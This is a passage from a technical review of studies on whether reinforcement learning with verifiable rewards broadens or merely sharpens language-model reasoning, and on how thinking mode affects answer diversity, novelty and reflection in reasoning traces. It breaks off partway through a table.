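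Their last argument uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a response of T tokens y_1 to y_T to a problem x, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) )

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, in the same range as the base model's most typical responses. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce every line of reasoning the trained model uses.

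A sample of two problems is small, and an average over a whole response can hide a rare but decisive step. If a 1,000-token response has a perplexity of 1.20, lowering the base model's probability for one token from nearly 1 to 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity only to 1.21. But if the solution depends on that token, the model would almost never find it.

Unlike the RLVR-trained models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. They also raised the temperature of the RLVR-trained models until their outputs were as unpredictable as the base models' outputs. This helped slightly at large k but didn't close the gap with the base models.

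### Solutions gained and lost, including ProRL

Averages can hide changes in which problems a model solves, so Wu and colleagues sorted individual problems by whether a model solved them only before RLVR, only after it, both times, or neither time. They call the pattern an "invisible leash" because RLVR made existing successes more reliable but added few new ones.

Their main test case was ProRL, a method for unusually long RLVR runs with several measures to keep a model's outputs from narrowing. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present ProRL as evidence for the optimistic view in *RL Grokking Recipe*, saying that the model it trained solved two-dimensional letter puzzles on which the starting model did poorly. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it wasn't a base model in the strict sense.

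Wu and colleagues took thousands of samples per question in most tests. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model didn't, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388 questions, and neither solved the remaining 793. An earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of samples, which supports the ProRL developers' claim for particular tasks. In every overall comparison, the trained model lost more questions than it gained, although the difference was sometimes small for larger models, such as 16 gained and 23 lost.

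Some of this movement is chance. If a model solves a question with probability 1 in 4,096 and is sampled 4,096 times in each of two runs, almost half the time only one run will contain a correct answer. But chance alone should produce roughly as many gains as losses, so it is unlikely to explain a split of 175 to 48. False positives are a more serious concern. Wu and colleagues warn that, with thousands of samples, even a few wrongly accepted answers can change the counts.

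On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL answered correctly 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle. RLVR therefore added no new puzzles to those solved, but it made the model far more useful to someone who asks only once.

Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics data, one with RLVR and the other by imitating example solutions. On Minerva, the RLVR model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the imitation model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitation model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RLVR model 55.2%. As with the distilled model of Yue and colleagues, the examples supplied solutions that the base model would seldom have sampled, while RLVR could reward only solutions the model produced.

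*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the criticism that many studies stop training after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find new solutions. The available runs give this criticism limited support. Coverage fell as Yue and colleagues trained for longer, and when Wu and colleagues tracked a model over 300 steps, some early gains later disappeared. ProRL trained for much longer and still lost more than it gained. But a long run with different rewards or problems might do better.

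### Unfamiliar problems and partial credit

Training data includes a lot of mathematics and programming, so base models may already know most of the useful methods in those fields. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on a wider range of problems. Their dataset, Guru, contains 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables.

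Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on problems from other areas. To improve at logic, simulation and tables, they needed training in the same area. Cheng and colleagues suggest that RLVR draws out existing skills in familiar areas and is more likely to teach new ones in unfamiliar areas. This explanation is plausible but not directly tested, because they inferred each area's familiarity from what pretraining data usually contains.

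Their pass@k results also varied with the task, model size, and sampling settings such as temperature and top-p. On Zebra Puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out who lives in which house and owns what, RLVR expanded the set of solvable problems at both model sizes.

Sun and colleagues report a far larger change. They built a set of programming problems called DELTA, which includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured symbols on their tapes. They invented a text notation for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so that neither could have been in any model's training data. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours.

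Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of this family's 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. This is stronger evidence of a low success rate than 128 failures on one puzzle. If the puzzles were equally hard, 12,800 failures would put the success rate below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence.

Ordinary RLVR made no progress, for a reason visible in the formula. GRPO scores attempt i by comparing its reward r_i with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem:

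A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If every attempt fails, all attempts get the same reward of zero, and the model has nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, rewarding the share of test tapes that a factory handled correctly. This raised the share of attempts that were complete solutions only slightly, to less than 1%. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family.

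This is a clear case of reinforcement learning making solutions reachable that repeated sampling had not found. It depended on partial credit, which, unlike pass/fail rewards, gave more reward to failed attempts that were closer to success. The model then produced complete solutions, which the second stage could reinforce. Sun and colleagues say that in easier settings RLVR mostly sharpens existing skills. Their trained models also did badly on problems that needed a different kind of strategy from the ones in training.

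### Power sampling and sharpening without training

If RLVR only moves probability towards responses that the base model already favours, it should be possible to get the same benefit without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. They raised the probability of each complete response y to a power α and rescaled the results to add up to one:

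p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ_y′ p(y′)^α

They found that α = 4 worked best. The method needs no correct answers, reward or training data.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a response has two steps, and the first is either A, with probability 0.4, or B, with probability 0.6. A has only one possible continuation, while B has three equally likely ones, so each complete B response has a probability of 0.2. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probabilities of complete responses, giving weights of 0.16 for A and 0.04 for each B response, so the model starts with A 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the first-step probabilities instead, giving 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so the model starts with B 69% of the time. Power sampling favors a first step that leads to one very probable response, even if another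 first step is more probable overall.

Nobody can compute the sum over all responses, so Karan and Du approximated the distribution. Their program picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based mainly on the probability the base model assigns it. It repeats this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, which uses about nine times as many tokens as normal sampling. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on benchmarks including HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

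| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RLVR (GRPO, trained on mathematics) | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to RLVR on mathematics and beat it on programming. On MATH500, it kept the base model's pass@k at large k, while the RLVR model scored lower. Karan and Du conclude that base models can reason much better than ordinary sampling suggests.

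Their table also shows that lowering the temperature alone gave about three quarters of the improvement on MATH500. Their most striking result, a lead of almost 60 points over RLVR on HumanEval, came from a different model, Phi-3.5-mini. RLVR had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so much of the lead reflects a training run that went badly on code.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that such samplers never get close to the distribution in the formula. They found that Karan and Du's procedure behaves like hill climbing, rarely accepting a rewrite unless it is more probable. For a later version of power sampling, they built a simple substitute that generates 16 responses together and regularly replaces the less probable ones with copies of the four most probable. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the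 substitute scored 70.0% on MATH500 and the power sampler scored 70.6%.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the intended distribution more faithfully. This raised one instruction-tuned model's GPQA score from 35.1% with low-temperature sampling to 41.0%, but the base model collapsed into very short answers. Shorter responses tend to be more probable, and raising probabilities to a power favors them even more.

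They also found that mild sharpening, with α = 1.5, increased pass@k at large k, whereas stronger sharpening reduced it. So sharpening doesn't always narrow the set of problems that a model solves. One possible reason is that mild sharpening reduces the small errors that ruin long solutions. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining a 1,000-token solution, only 37% of attempts avoid such an error. Halving the chance per token raises that share to 61%, which makes a rare solution easier to find.

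### A few decisions that carry most of the gain

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on harder problems, the 120 from AIME 2022 to 2025. RLVR had raised the accuracy of their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, power sampling did not consistently improve on ordinary or greedy decoding, for this model or a larger one. Its outputs also more often became repetitive or ended without an answer, so the sampler, rather than sharpening itself, may explain some of the failure.

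Another experiment combined the base model and its trained version. At each step, both models ranked possible next tokens given the text so far. If they ranked the same token first, the program sampled from the base model; otherwise, it used the trained model's first choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from RLVR.

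Part of the effect came from the first word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Most of the rest came from later choices. In a group of successful responses, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording rather than obvious reasoning words. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%, although the trained model used the word often. The base model evidently needed to reconsider at the right moments, which can't be identified by a rule that ignores the content.

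The combination also avoided much of RLVR's loss of coverage:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RLVR | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The combination's lead over the RLVR model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is just short of significance. Choosing one of the two models at random to write each whole response did no better than the RLVR model, so the benefit came from mixing them within a response.

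These results weaken the claim that sharpening explains everything, but they don't refute it. The borrowed tokens were not the ones the base model ranked most likely, but they may have been the second most likely. And as the example with steps A and B shows, sharpening complete responses can change which first step is most likely. Zhang and colleagues accept that they haven't found reasoning that the base model could never produce, but they show that a few unlikely tokens can redirect a response of thousands. Averaging perplexity over the whole response could easily hide those few tokens.

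### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL succeeded 28% of the time on one attempt and its starting model 4%. At 1,024 attempts, ProRL reached only 30% and the starting model 40%. Training therefore appears to improve ability greatly at small k and reduce it at large k. Among the models of Zhang and colleagues, RLVR was clearly ahead at 64 attempts but level at 256. Small k better reflects what a user gets from a single request, while large k matters more when a program can check thousands of attempts. Some researchers now train models for pass@k directly.

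The choice of task explains part of the disagreement over power sampling. With the same base model, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling gave a gain of about two percentage points on MATH500 and no consistent gain on AIME. Even on MATH500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR in their three pairs of models. Karan and Du, who used other models and training runs, found it nearly level with RLVR on the same test, so the task can't be the whole explanation. Task choice probably also explains much of the contrast between the losses on standard mathematics tests and the gains on Zebra Puzzles, because RLVR can lose many more problems than it can gain when the base model already solves almost all of them.

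The evidence on model size is weaker. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer questions than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, but they also had different starting models and training methods. Cheng and colleagues made a better comparison by training two sizes on the same data, and found that the pattern changed with size. No model in these experiments has more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the systems that have recently proved open problems in mathematics.

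None of these factors explains the result on the Manufactoria puzzles. Sun and colleagues trained the same model on the same puzzles with and without the partial-credit stage, and only the run that began with partial credit learned to solve them.

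## Comparisons of thinking on and off in open-ended tasks

Exploration is easier to detect in open-ended tasks than in mathematics. In mathematics, thinking mode can raise a model's score without any search, and a model that gets better at problems with one correct answer gives fewer different answers. A request for a story or a research idea has many good answers, and a model can usually give an acceptable one immediately. If reasoning leads a model beyond its first response, its answers to such requests should be more varied, more unusual or better with thinking mode on than off.

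### How researchers score variety, novelty and quality

The most common measure of variety uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If e_i is the list for answer i, the diversity of K answers to the same prompt is

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

The sum runs over all pairs of answers, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. D is therefore 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 when they have little in common. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate the effective number of different answers. For 16 answers, it ranges from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated).

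Responses can vary in wording without varying much in content. When Karouzos and colleagues gave Olmo 3 story prompts, a measure based on distinct runs of words rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished thinking model, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Differences in wording can also affect embedding measures. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* that two research ideas with different wording or framing may share the same scientific approach. Wrong answers can also raise measured diversity. The Olmo 3 base model's answers to a set of programming problems had a diversity of 0.41, but the correct ones had only 0.12.

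Another method sorts answers into functional equivalence classes, which are groups of answers that would serve a user equally well, and counts the groups. For long answers, whether two belong in the same group is a matter of judgement, and the score doesn't reflect partial overlap. For this reason, Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) rejected the same-or-different scoring of an earlier test, NoveltyBench, and used a continuous distance in their benchmark, CREATE.

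Researchers can also assign each answer to a category and compute the entropy of the categories. If a share p_c of the answers falls in category c, and there are n categories, the normalized entropy is

H = −(1 / log n) Σ_c p_c log p_c

The normalized entropy H is 1 when all n categories are equally common and 0 when every answer falls in one category. Raising n to the power H gives the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret. Entropy ignores differences within a category, so it depends heavily on how the researchers defined the categories.

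Studies usually measure novelty as the distance between an answer and a reference, such as the papers a model has just read or the standard solution to a programming problem. Programs can test the quality of code, but most studies use another language model to judge stories and ideas. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues compared their judges' ratings of 20 ideas with those of three doctoral students. The rank correlation with the students' average ratings was 0.68 for novelty relative to the supplied papers but only 0.31 for quality, so small differences in judged quality are weak evidence of real differences.

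### Olmo 3 from base model to finished model

The most detailed comparison is the one by Karouzos and colleagues, who tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters each. Starting from one base model, the versions follow three lines of training:

- The Think line goes through imitation of reasoning traces, preference training and RLVR.
- The Instruct line goes through the same three stages, but with data that teaches direct answers.
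- The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with six variants for different rewards and lengths of training.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

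| Line | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models lost diversity at different stages but ended with nearly the same amount. Sixteen answers from either model contained the equivalent of about 1.8 different ones, compared with 3.4 for the base model. Training the model to reason before answering did not make its final answers noticeably more varied than training it to answer directly.

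Karouzos and colleagues attribute the timing of the losses to the training data. The Think line imitated traces from only two models, while the Instruct line's examples came from a wider range of sources. The Instruct line's imitation stage started from the Think model that had just finished its own, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so further training can evidently undo some of the collapse. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of having more sources, because the Instruct data also left out reasoning traces and added new kinds of task.

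RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a collapse. But the RL-Zero models were much less capable. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

### Suppressing the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues then gave the Think models the same tasks with their reasoning suppressed. If reasoning supplied variety, the answers should have become more alike, and if it caused the narrowing, they should have become more varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that suppressing it did not restore diversity on any task. Their detailed results support this for most tasks but not for summaries. Averaging those results for the finished Think model gives the following embedding diversities:

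| Tasks | Base model | Reasoning on | Reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 summarization tasks | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 12 other tasks | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The summaries written without reasoning were more varied but much worse. For news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without. Much of the extra variety may come from the summaries having different flaws.

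Across the other 12 tasks, small changes in diversity cancelled out. Suppressing the reasoning made stories slightly more varied (from 0.20 to 0.25) but halved the diversity of answers to HumanEval's programming problems (from 0.12 to 0.06). It also cut accuracy by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on both HumanEval and geometry problems. In this family of models, reasoning greatly improved accuracy but barely changed how many different answers the model reached. The result comes from one small model, and its training had not prepared it to answer without a reasoning trace.

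### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Losing diversity is harmless when only wrong answers disappear. For example, a base model might give eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones, while a trained model gives 16 correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. Any loss that remains among the correct answers is a real narrowing.

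That part varied widely, from less than 10% for HumanEval to 83% for instructions with checkable requirements. It was between 57% and 64% for mathematics and 38% for MBPP, a set of short Python problems. These figures are rough. Applying the same calculation to the reported average diversities for the base and Think models on MBPP gives about 65% rather than 38%. One possible reason for the gap is that diversity among correct answers can be measured only for prompts with at least two of them, so the averages for different models cover different prompts.

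Sampling repeatedly helps less when a model's correct answers are less varied. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. The Think model gained only 0.4 percentage points, partly because it was already at 93%. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because two models were both about 49% accurate before voting. An RL-Zero model gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model with its reasoning suppressed gained 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse.

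Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect answers. A judge preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The Think model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one story, but may not be for someone who wants 16 story ideas.

### Research ideas with and without thinking mode

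Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* that switching on thinking mode narrowed the range of research ideas. They collected 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they used a language model to extract the main idea and identify four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. They then gave other models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea with a motivation and a method.

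Chen and colleagues classified every idea on two axes, each with seven categories. One axis is the opportunity, or the reason a study is worth doing, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or separate bodies of work to connect. The other is the method, such as a formal derivation, a new measurement or a synthesis of existing approaches. GPT-5.4-mini assigned the categories, after two of the researchers had checked its labels on 150 papers. The researchers agreed closely with the model, with average Cohen's kappa values of 0.84 and 0.81 on the two axes (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

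Without thinking mode, the models already favored one kind of opportunity. Between 47% and 64% of the ideas from the nine main models proposed a bridge between separate literatures, methods or kinds of evidence, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Two models also ran with thinking mode on, and both moved further in the same direction:

| Model | Bridge ideas | Synthesis methods | Entropy of opportunities | Entropy of methods |
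|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 38.7% | 0.658 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 71.1% | 52.2% | 0.481 | 0.649 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 22.5% | 0.683 | 0.845 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 59.1% | 30.7% | 0.620 | 0.823 |
| Human papers | 12.1% | 5.1% | 0.926 | 0.920 |

Thinking reduced the range of opportunities in Qwen3-8B's ideas from the equivalent of about 3.6 equally common categories to about 2.5, compared with about 6.1 for the human papers. Each set has thousands of ideas, so chance can't explain these shifts.

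Individual ideas from Qwen3-8B got somewhat better at the same time. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 20.6% of the ideas generated without thinking as superficial combinations of earlier work, compared with 11.0% of those generated with thinking. It also rated the ideas generated with thinking as less generic. These scores hardly changed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The human figures are an imperfect standard because published papers have passed peer review and their authors knew far more than the few abstracts the models were given. This matters less for the comparison between thinking on and off, since both conditions used the same inputs. The instructions might matter more. The models were told to look for research gaps across the supplied papers, and thinking may have made them follow that instruction more closely, producing more bridges. Chen and colleagues also found the general preference for bridges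 under other prompts, so the wording probably doesn't explain the preference itself, but it could have contributed to the increase with thinking on.

Each model gave one idea for each set of papers, so the entropy measures how much the kinds of idea varied over thousands of different requests, not the diversity across samples for the same request. A model could propose a bridge nearly every time and still give ten different bridges if asked about the same papers ten times.

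### Ideas from supplied literature

Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues did generate ideas repeatedly from the same papers. They collected 45,000 ideas from ten open models on 15 machine learning topics. Some prompts gave only the topic, while others included eight recent papers chosen by one of five search methods. In a further comparison, switching reasoning on made ideas more novel relative to the supplied papers for all four models tested. For three of the models, the ideas also improved in quality but became less diverse.

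As with Qwen3-8B, individual ideas improve while the collection becomes less varied. The gain in novelty is more credible than the gain in quality, because the judge's novelty scores tracked the students' ratings fairly well and the measure of quality is much weaker. This kind of novelty is limited, though, because an idea can differ from the eight papers in the prompt and still be one that the model would suggest to almost anyone working on the topic.

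Changing the source papers had a clearer effect on diversity than changing the model's reasoning. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 6% to 18% less diverse than ideas based on the topic alone. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues also pooled ideas from ten different sets of papers. With four of the five search methods, the pooled ideas were 10% to 18% more diverse than ideas based on the topic alone. The fifth method, which chose similar papers each time, gave no gain.

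To measure each paper's influence on an idea, the researchers removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed over the text of the idea. They then identified the most influential paper for each of the idea's four parts (motivation, central idea, approach and plan for testing). In 79% of ideas, these were all drawn from just one or two of the eight papers. Even when the researchers shuffled the papers, whichever was listed first accounted for between 22% and 35% of the total influence, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 12.5%.

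These results fit the reasoning behind Branwen's daydreaming proposal, which uses random starting points to override a model's defaults. A model given the same material each time tends to start the same way. Researchers have tried other ways to widen the range of responses, such as having a model think in another language or list and revise its options.

### Stories

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, along with stories people had posted in reply, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. To measure similarity, they had a judge read a reference story and two others, then choose the one whose plot and themes were closer to the reference. A model's self-similarity is how often, when the reference was by that model, the judge chose the model's second story over a story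 by another writer.

Self-similarity was between 80% and 90% for most of the larger models and 31% for human writers treated as a single group. In a separate experiment comparing thinking on and off, Qwen3 30B's self-similarity was 83.5% without thinking and 89.8% with it. The comparison for OLMo 3.1 is unclear because Thennal D K and Hatzel describe the thinking version's self-similarity as lower, but report 93.5% for that version and 89.8% for the direct one. The two versions were also trained separately, so training could explain a difference in either direction. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that reasoning has at most a mild effect, which varies between model families.

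The Qwen3 result is weak evidence of narrowing. The judge for this experiment was a small model that agreed with human readers 77% of the time. Self-similarity also depends on which other writers are in the comparison. If thinking gave Qwen3's stories a shared feature that no other writer used, the judge would pair them more often, even if they differed more from each other in every other way.

### Programming problems that forbid the usual solution

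The most favorable result for reasoning comes from tasks that rule out the obvious answer. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contains two sets of programming problems. The 1,308 combination problems require a program that joins ideas from different areas, such as data processing and graph algorithms. The 551 exploration problems start from an ordinary task and add restrictions. After one model solves the task, another forbids a technique used in the solution, such as a particular operator or kind of loop. The first model then has to find a different solution, and the restrictions accumulate until it fails.

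Each solution's score is its quality multiplied by its novelty. Quality is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. For exploration problems, novelty is the distance from a solution written without the restrictions. For combination problems, it is the average distance from the separate programs that the problem's creators combined.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues ran small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. Thinking helped almost not at all on the combination problems but clearly helped on the exploration problems. They suggest that combining ideas depends mostly on recalling the right knowledge, while the restrictions in exploration problems define a space that a model can search step by step.

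The exploration problems disallow a model's usual solution, so they test almost directly whether reasoning can reach options outside the quick response. They resemble the theoretical example in which a trace lists the obvious answers and rules them out, except that here the list is in the problem statement. The result supports the idea that models can search when told what to avoid, but it doesn't show that they would look for an unusual solution if the usual one were allowed.

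The combined score also makes it hard to tell what improved. Suppose a model solves 20% of the problems without thinking and 40% with it, while the average novelty of its working programs falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Its score still rises from 0.12 to 0.20. Similarly, larger Qwen2.5 models produced working solutions more often than smaller ones, but novelty stayed level or fell, so nearly all of the increase in their creativity scores came from correctness.

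### Why a wider search can make answers more alike

Nearly all of these experiments compare only final answers, so a model that weighs many options and always picks the same one looks as if it never explored.

A wider search can reduce the variety of final answers. Suppose a request has ten good answers, which a model always ranks in the same order. In each run, the model considers a random subset of them in its trace and gives the one it ranks highest. The more answers it considers, the more likely it is to include its top-ranked answer and give that one again.

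| Options considered in each trace | Chance of giving the top-ranked answer | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Across-sample diversity would rank the models in reverse order of how much they explore. The model that considers only one option has the most varied answers, and the model that considers all ten gives the same answer every time.

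Thinking may have increased bridge ideas by making Qwen3-8B settle more firmly into its usual pattern, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret the result. Alternatively, the model may have considered several kinds of idea in each trace and chosen a bridge more consistently. The drop in superficial combinations fits this second explanation, since comparing more options should improve the one chosen, but it also fits a model that took its first idea and spent the rest of the trace refining it. Telling these explanations apart would require examining the traces.

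The same problem affects the Olmo 3 results. Equal diversity with and without reasoning could mean that the traces contained no alternatives, or that they contained many and the model rejected them for the same reasons each time.

### Scoring a set of answers together

CREATE avoids part of this problem by requiring many answers in a single response. For each of its 931 questions, the model has to give as many strong and distinct connections as it can between a person, gene or chemical and something else, so giving only one lowers its score. For example, one question is how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One answer is that Vettel drove for Toro Rosso, as did Max Verstappen, who is Piquet's partner.

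Wadhwa and colleagues score each connection by its weakest link. Sharing a small team is a strong link because few people could share it, while having the same nationality is usually a weak one. Any false link reduces the quality of the whole connection to zero. The score for a set of connections is

s = max Σ_i γ^(i−1) f(u_i) min_{j<i} d(u_i, u_j)

Here f(u_i) is the quality of connection i, d is its distance from an earlier connection in the list, and the maximum is over all possible orders. The first connection has no predecessor, so its distance counts as 1. The factor γ is below 1 and gives later connections less weight, to represent a reader's limited patience. With γ at 0.9, two unrelated connections with qualities 5 and 4 score 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6. If the second is nearly a copy of the first, with a distance of 0.05, the total is 5.18.

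Wadhwa and colleagues tested models with and without thinking. They ran GPT-5-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and open thinking models with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The strongest commercial models scored highest, but no single model found most of the strong connections. Thinking models did not always do better than those that answered directly, even with large token budgets, and using more reasoning tokens did not reliably raise the score.

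The comparisons between thinking and direct models mostly involve different models, so they provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning. The comparisons between reasoning budgets are better controlled, but they measure only the effect of reasoning for longer, not of reasoning versus answering directly. If longer traces were mainly a search for further options, they should have raised the score on a task that rewards every good addition. The model may instead have used the extra tokens to check facts, or to search but find only connections it already had, and neither would add much to the score.

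## Studies of how many alternatives appear in reasoning traces

Researchers have also studied how many alternatives appear in reasoning traces. A long trace may contain many options or repeated restatements of one, so researchers need rules for what to count as a separate option.

### How researchers code a trace

Suppose someone asks a model how many diagonals a hexagon has. The model starts to describe a drawing and gives up. It then reasons that each of the 6 corners has 3 diagonals and each diagonal has 2 ends, which gives 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. Finally, it takes the 15 pairs of corners, subtracts the 6 sides and gets 9 again. Researchers have three main ways to code such a trace:

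- They can split it into episodes by labelling each sentence with its purpose, such as exploring, calculating or checking. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, used this method.
- They can mark each candidate answer and check whether a later one replaces an earlier one, as Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did. Here both candidates are 9, so nothing changes.
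- They can draw the trace as a graph, with a branch for each approach, and note which branches the model abandoned. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this. The hexagon trace has three approaches, one of them abandoned.

The same trace therefore contains three approaches but only one distinct answer. Language models do most of the labelling, and people check samples. Reviewers accepted 94% of 426 candidate answers in Kang and colleagues' sample. GPT-5 labelled the sentences for Li and colleagues and agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

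### Later answers mostly confirm the first

Kang and colleagues studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 traces from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. They called the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before. The share that replaced a wrong answer with the right one was mostly below 2%. Text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

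The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because it includes reflections on answers that were already right and couldn't be corrected. For example, a model might produce 100 traces with five reflections each and reach the right answer first in 80 of them. If it later corrects itself in five of the other 20, only 1% of the 500 reflections are corrections, but they fix a quarter of the wrong first answers. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting it continue therefore removed about a fifth of its errors, although the program that detected candidate answers may have stopped some traces too early.

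Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. On MATH500, they reached a candidate answer early and returned to it several times. On AIME, they reached their first candidate later and produced fewer after it. If models reflected mainly to find better answers, they would probably reflect more on hard problems. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, which spent 56% of its tokens on checking in school arithmetic problems and 11% in olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1 did not spend a larger share on checking in the easier problems.

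Reinforcement learning also barely improved reflection. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 percentage points and the contribution of later reflections by only 0.1. Most of the useful reasoning evidently happens before the first candidate answer, and this method doesn't look for alternatives there.

### Exploration before the first answer

Li and colleagues use eight labels to cover the whole trace. Seven come from Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematics education researcher who studied recordings of students and mathematicians thinking aloud as they solved problems. These are reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying and monitoring (comments on how the work is going). Li and colleagues added the eighth, for giving the answer. They applied the labels to 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 olympiad-level problems.

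| Model | Tokens per response | Share spent exploring |
|---|---|---|
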